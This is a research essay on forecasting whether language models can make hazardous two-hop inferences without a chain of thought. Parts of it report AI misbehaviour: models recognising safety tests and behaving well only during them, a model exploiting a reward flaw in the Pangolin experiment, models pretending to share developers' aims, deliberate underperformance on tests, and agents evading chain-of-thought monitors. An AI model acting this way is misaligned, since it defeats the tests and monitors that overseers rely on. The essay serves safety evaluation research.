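A model might also infer facts about its own training or evaluation. It could recognize a safety test because it was trained on papers describing the test, and behave well only while the test lasts. Most of the danger is that the model could do this without writing out the inference, since writing "this looks like a test" would reveal that it had recognized the test.

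The usual tests of hazardous technical knowledge mostly measure whether a model knows the premises. WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used, has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. According to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick answers 86.4% of the biology questions correctly, and Code World Model, a model built for programming, answers 78.1%. These scores suggest that both models know many of the relevant individual facts, but they don't show whether the models can combine them.

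General science scores are a poor guide even to how well a model knows the premises of a dangerous inference. *FUSE* (2026) describes a set of 3,773 chemistry and biology questions, including smaller groups chosen for their relevance to misuse. On 138 questions about enabling knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku scored 16.8 points lower than on the full set, and Kimi K3 scored 14.8 points lower. A forecaster who used these models' general scores to estimate their knowledge of a hazardous premise would probably overestimate it.

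### Facts about the model's own tests

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, wanted to predict when models would develop situational awareness. A model is situationally aware, in their sense, if it knows it is a model and can recognize whether it is being tested or used. They measured how well models could act on facts from training that the prompt doesn't mention, an ability they thought situational awareness would require.

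"Taken out of context: On measuring situational awareness in LLMs" describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's replies. The researchers then asked the model a question in English and had it answer as Pangolin would, without a chain of thought. The model passed if it replied in German.

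When the training data repeated each description 300 times in the same words, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6% across the seven chatbots. The untrained model scored 2%, and the researchers attributed the difference to errors in the automatic marking. When they paraphrased each description in 300 ways instead, the score rose to 17%. A count of documents that mention both Pangolin and German would barely distinguish the two training sets, so the variety of the documents matters as well as their number.

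In a two-hop version, the prompt referred to the chatbot only as the assistant made by a fictitious company, Latent. Pangolin's release by Latent was stated in some training documents, and its task, replying in German, was described in others. The best model scored only 9%, but with one prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the questions. The documents about Pangolin's task shared no keywords with that prompt, so a search for the prompt's keywords would not have found them.

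Another experiment tested whether such knowledge could help a model exploit a flaw in its training. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA 7B to write film reviews as Pangolin, with a reward of up to 1 for positive sentiment and a further 10 for writing in German. The prompt didn't mention German. A model already trained on the descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 steps, and its average reward reached 9.16. A model trained on the same data without those descriptions never learned to exploit the flaw, and its reward levelled off at about 0.94.

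Berglund and colleagues call this a toy setting and say that even a perfect score on their tests would not show a dangerous degree of situational awareness. The models were also weak by today's standards. Accuracy rose with size in both families they tested, which was an early sign that later models would improve on these low scores.

Later experiments found more capable versions of the same ability. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o was trained on facts about fictitious chatbots and then on examples of one chatbot's replies, and it could infer which chatbot had produced them. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarizes work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky choices could describe themselves as "risky" without having been told so. It also cites studies in which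 leading models used knowledge from training to act unsafely, including by pretending to share their developers' aims.

Document counts are especially hard to use for inferences a model makes about itself. A researcher can search for the names of the head and the answer in a two-hop question, but here the head is the model, which the prompt may call only "you", and the answer may be a way of behaving. The model also has to recognize that a text describes it. Berglund and colleagues compare a model that fails to do this to an actor with amnesia who reads a newspaper story about Brad Pitt without realizing that he is Brad Pitt. Pair counts don't measure whether a model has made that connection. The documents may also not name the right model, since a developer's web pages at the time of training describe its earlier models.

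### A procedure for making the forecast

For technical inferences, a forecaster could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the head, bridge and answer, with every alias for each.
2. Count the documents that mention the head with the bridge, the bridge with the answer, and the head with the answer. Count near-identical copies once, and note how varied the remaining documents are.
3. Estimate the probability that the model will know each single fact.
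4. Estimate the probability that it will join two known facts, using results for harmless questions with the same type of bridge.
5. Adjust for attribution scores, if any are available.
6. Record the forecast, then test the model with direct answers only, discarding any reply that names the bridge first.
7. Score the forecast against the result.

The estimates combine into a simple formula. Let K be the probability that the model knows both facts, J the probability that it joins them if it does, and S the probability that it reaches the answer some other way if it doesn't join them:

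P(correct) = K × J + (1 − K × J) × S

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model has learned one fact and an 80% chance that it has learned the other. If these chances are independent, K is 0.72. With J at 0.8 and S at 0.05, the forecast is 0.576 + 0.424 × 0.05, or about 60%. But the chances are probably not independent, because a model that has learned one obscure fact about a subject is more likely to have learned another. If every model that learned the second fact had also learned the first, K would be 0.8 and the forecast would be about 66%.

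A safety forecast should include the term for shortcuts, even though tests of latent inference try to exclude them, because a memorized link to a dangerous conclusion is as useful to an attacker as a genuine inference. But the forecaster should report the shortcut and inference terms separately, because they need different remedies. Removing documents that mention the head entity and the answer together might eliminate the shortcut but leave the two-step route intact.

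K is the easiest part to estimate. Smith and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts recall from a model's size and a topic's frequency, though they fitted it to scholarly references rather than single facts. Querying an earlier model of the same family might give a better estimate.

Estimating J is much harder, and attribution scores offer limited help. To compute an influence score for an answer, a researcher has to run the finished model on the question and measure the probability it gives to that answer, which already tests the inference directly. A forecast would need scores from a smaller or partly trained model, and rankings of individual documents carry over poorly from one training run to another. The type of document that supports an inference may be more stable across runs.

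Matlin and colleagues treat prediction as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. To show that attribution predicts something, researchers must test its predictions on results they didn't use to make them. Even then, predicting attribution scores would not show what happens when a developer changes the training data.

### Why the head–answer count is not enough

The simplest forecast would use only the number of documents that mention both the head and the answer. Yang and colleagues built their question set, SOCRATES, so that this number is zero in their proxy corpus for every question. A forecast from that count alone would therefore give every question the same probability. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet's latent composability was 82.6% on questions with a country as the bridge and 6.7% on those with a year.

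The Brier score measures how much this matters. For each question, take the forecast probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. The score is the average squared difference over N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% for everything scores 0.25, and a forecaster who is certain and always wrong scores 1. If a forecaster gives the same probability f to a group of questions and the model gets a share r of them right, the score for the group is

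r(1 − f)² + (1 − r)f²

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall rate on SOCRATES was 8.4%. A forecaster who used that figure for the country questions would score

0.826 × 0.916² + 0.174 × 0.084² ≈ 0.69

which is far worse than forecasting 50%. A forecaster who used 82.6% would score

0.826 × 0.174² + 0.174 × 0.826² ≈ 0.14

Knowing the type of bridge would reduce the error on these questions by about four-fifths, while knowing the head–answer count would not reduce it.

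The score of 0.14 is a best case, because the forecast was scored on the same questions used to set it. Most of the country questions are about national anthems. If the model got only 60% of a new batch right, the same forecast of 82.6% would score about 0.29, slightly worse than forecasting 50%.

An average over the whole question set would hide most of the effect of bridge type. The overall rate implies that only about 2% of the scored questions had country bridges, if we ignore the few with universities or cities. Using the correct rate for each type would therefore improve the average score only from about 0.077 to 0.064, even though ignoring bridge type produces a forecast of 8.4% for inferences that the model usually makes. Forecasters should report scores for each type of inference, especially if the dangerous ones are a small minority.

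A positive co-occurrence count can mislead as badly as a count of zero. The composed sentences that Karmim and colleagues wrote always contained both the head and the answer, but models learned the two-hop answers only when some of the sentences left out the bridge. So a forecaster would also need to know how the documents expressed the connection.

The counts still help to estimate K and S. If a dangerous conclusion appears alongside its subject in thousands of documents, a model will probably know it without inferring it. If the head never appears with the bridge, the model may lack the first fact. But SOCRATES gives no reason to think that the head–answer count predicts J.

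### The closest existing forecasts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closest to forecasting a model's behaviour from its training data in *From Data to Behavior*. They asked whether fine-tuning on apparently harmless examples would give a model an unexpected preference, such as one for pandas, or make it less safe, but they didn't study latent inference.

Their method starts with the model before fine-tuning. The model reads the candidate examples, and the researchers average its internal vectors at the last token of each example. They then add this average, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's internal vectors while it answers test questions:

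new vector = old vector + strength × average for the data

If the altered model names pandas more often, they predict that fine-tuning will have the same effect. The table shows the share of answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model, that named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
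| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were good. The forecast for Reagan got the direction of the change right but not its size, and the forecast for New York got both wrong. The researchers tried a range of strengths and reported the best result, and it is unclear how they would choose a strength without knowing the outcome. The successes are therefore weaker evidence that the method can forecast.

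The failure of the simpler methods is more informative. A keyword search and GPT-4o, which read the examples, both predicted a rate of zero for every preference. The researchers had removed examples that seemed related to the target, so a keyword search was unlikely to work. But developers who filter a pretraining corpus face a similar problem, because they have already removed the documents that plainly state the dangerous conclusion.

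The method also predicted that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions with no safety content would raise the rate of unsafe replies from 40.75% to 52.10%. The actual rate was 44.85%. The method used about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. But it needs a model that can already read the data, so it can't directly forecast what a model will learn from scratch. All the examples in each training set also pushed the model in the same direction, whereas the premises of a dangerous inference would be scattered through unrelated text.

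Other researchers forecast behaviour from smaller or partly trained models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work, explains that developers can predict a model's overall loss before training, but that individual capabilities may appear abruptly and break the trend. Researchers therefore forecast narrower outcomes, such as whether a model will memorize a particular passage.

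The survey also describes a predictor of future reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model) that uses measurements taken during training. Its ROC-AUC was 0.82, so it ranked a randomly chosen case that led to reward hacking above a randomly chosen one that didn't 82% of the time. This suggests that a behaviour can be predicted before it appears, but the prediction is based on measurements of the model rather than counts of its training documents.

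### Obstacles to forecasting from documents

Most researchers outside a company can't search its training data. Karmim and colleagues say this makes it impossible to diagnose why proprietary models fail to combine facts. It also makes it hard to forecast when the models will succeed. A developer can search its own corpus, so forecasting is more practical inside the company, but outsiders without access can't check the forecasts.

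The developer also has to decide what to search for. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so keywords alone don't separate them. The same terms may appear together in a vaccine study and in a description of how to misuse a pathogen. A high co-occurrence count could mean that many documents contain the premises of a dangerous inference, or only that many documents discuss the subject.

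Synthetic data changes the co-occurrence counts, because a model that writes training text may combine premises that no human-written document combined. The developer can also search this text if it keeps a copy, but outsiders would have no public text from which to estimate these combinations.

Later training is harder to account for. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task and training strengthens the successful ones. If a successful attempt joins two premises, training may reinforce the connection even though neither the pretraining corpus nor the list of tasks contains it. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can also improve models' control over what their chains of thought contain. That could change how much a monitor sees, even if the model's ability to join facts stayed the same.

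A forecaster can assign probabilities only to inferences that someone has listed. If a field has 10,000 hazardous facts and each leads to 20 others, there are 200,000 two-hop chains and 4 million three-hop chains. Software could generate the list from a database, but most of the chains would be useless or harmless, and experts would have to find the few that matter. The database would also omit conclusions that depend on many weak clues, as when a model identified an unnamed city from thousands of distances.

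The Brier score is misleading when successes are rare. If a model can make only one of 1,000 listed inferences, a forecast of 0% for all of them gets a nearly perfect score of 0.001 but misses the one dangerous case. Forecasters should also report how many of the successes they ranked near the top, and how often the model could make inferences that they had called nearly impossible.

### Rare answers from a tested model

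Direct tests can also miss rare events, because a model may refuse or fail in every trial of a small evaluation and still give a dangerous answer to one of the millions of questions it receives after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) showed in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers can partly overcome this by measuring the probability of a dangerous answer to each question rather than just counting dangerous answers.

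For each question, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a harmful answer, then examined how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of questions. They assumed that if p is the probability that only one question in n exceeds, −log(−log p) rises linearly with log n. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log p by the same factor.

Suppose that one question in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Using natural logarithms, −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two-thirds. Multiplying 4.6 by two-thirds again gives about 3.07, which corresponds to a probability of 4.6% for the worst question in 10,000. Repeating the multiplication gives about 13% for the worst in 100,000. A developer could make this forecast without seeing any harmful answers in the evaluation.

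The researchers tested the method on requests for harmful information about chemical and biological substances. They used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

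A factor of ten is a large error if the forecast is 5%. The method relies on the ten riskiest questions in the evaluation and assumes that later questions will resemble the ones tested. It doesn't cover attackers who adapt their questions to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues measured harmful output regardless of how the model produced it, so their results don't distinguish recalled facts from latent inferences. Researchers could apply the same method to the probability a model gives to the answer of a two-hop question without chain of thought, but apparently nobody has published such a test.

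### Choosing what to test

Once a model exists, asking it a question is usually easier and more reliable than searching billions of documents to predict its answer. A direct test reflects the effects of private documents, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, as well as the model's general ability to reason without writing out its steps, which can change with its architecture even when the documents stay the same.

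Direct tests can go beyond questions with a known answer. Balesni and colleagues recommend tests in which an agent attempts a whole task while another model reads its chain of thought. If the agent completes a harmful task and the monitor notices nothing, the developer knows that the monitor can miss such a task, even without knowing whether the agent relied on facts that appeared together in training documents. Such a test may also reveal a dangerous inference that nobody thought to list.

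Corpus analysis is more useful for deciding which questions to ask a model. Writing good questions about hazardous subjects and checking the answers both require experts. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate inferences, the model can make 50 of them, and experts have time to test 500. Testing 500 at random would find two or three. If a corpus-based ranking put 20 of the 50 in its top 500, testing those 500 would find all 20, even if the ranking's probabilities were badly wrong.

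The ranking should favour pairs of well-documented premises whose connecting entity appears in many other combinations. The evidence on country bridges and on practice as a second hop supports these criteria better than it supports a high head–answer count. Experts should also test a random sample of low-scoring inferences, because otherwise they would never discover that the ranking was wrong.

Corpus analysis also doesn't depend on how the model behaves when tested. A model that detects a safety test might deliberately give wrong answers, but the premises would still be in the corpus. If a model failed questions about a hazardous subject but easily answered harmless questions with similar counts and the same type of bridge, the developer would have a reason to try different prompts or further training before concluding that the model lacked the ability. The difference wouldn't prove deception,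 because it might also come from an ordinary refusal or from the limits of the counts.

Matlin and colleagues warn that maps linking abilities to their sources could help people poison training data or concentrate harmful skills in a model. A ranked list of hazardous premises and the conclusions they support would also be dangerous, because anyone who read it would learn the conclusions directly. Developers could publish the method and its scores on harmless subjects, and tightly restrict access to the hazardous list.

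A fair trial of the procedure could start with a harmless stand-in, such as chains of facts about rare diseases. Researchers would use a model whose full corpus they can search, make several versions of the forecast before testing the model, and then compare them. One version would use only the average success rate of the previous model in the same family. Others would add, one at a time, that model's answer to each question, the type of bridge, the three document counts and the attribution scores. Researchers should also include a version based on perplexity, because it tracks reasoning without a chain of thought and, as draganover notes, both OpenAI and Anthropic have published their scores.

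Perplexity is a single number for each model, so it might predict how many inferences the model can make but not which ones. The previous model's answers would be the strongest baseline to compare the counts against. If adding the counts to those answers improves the forecast, even for bridge types that weren't used to fit it, developers would have a good reason to search their training data for dangerous inferences. If it doesn't, testing the previous model would take less work as a way to predict what the next one can infer.
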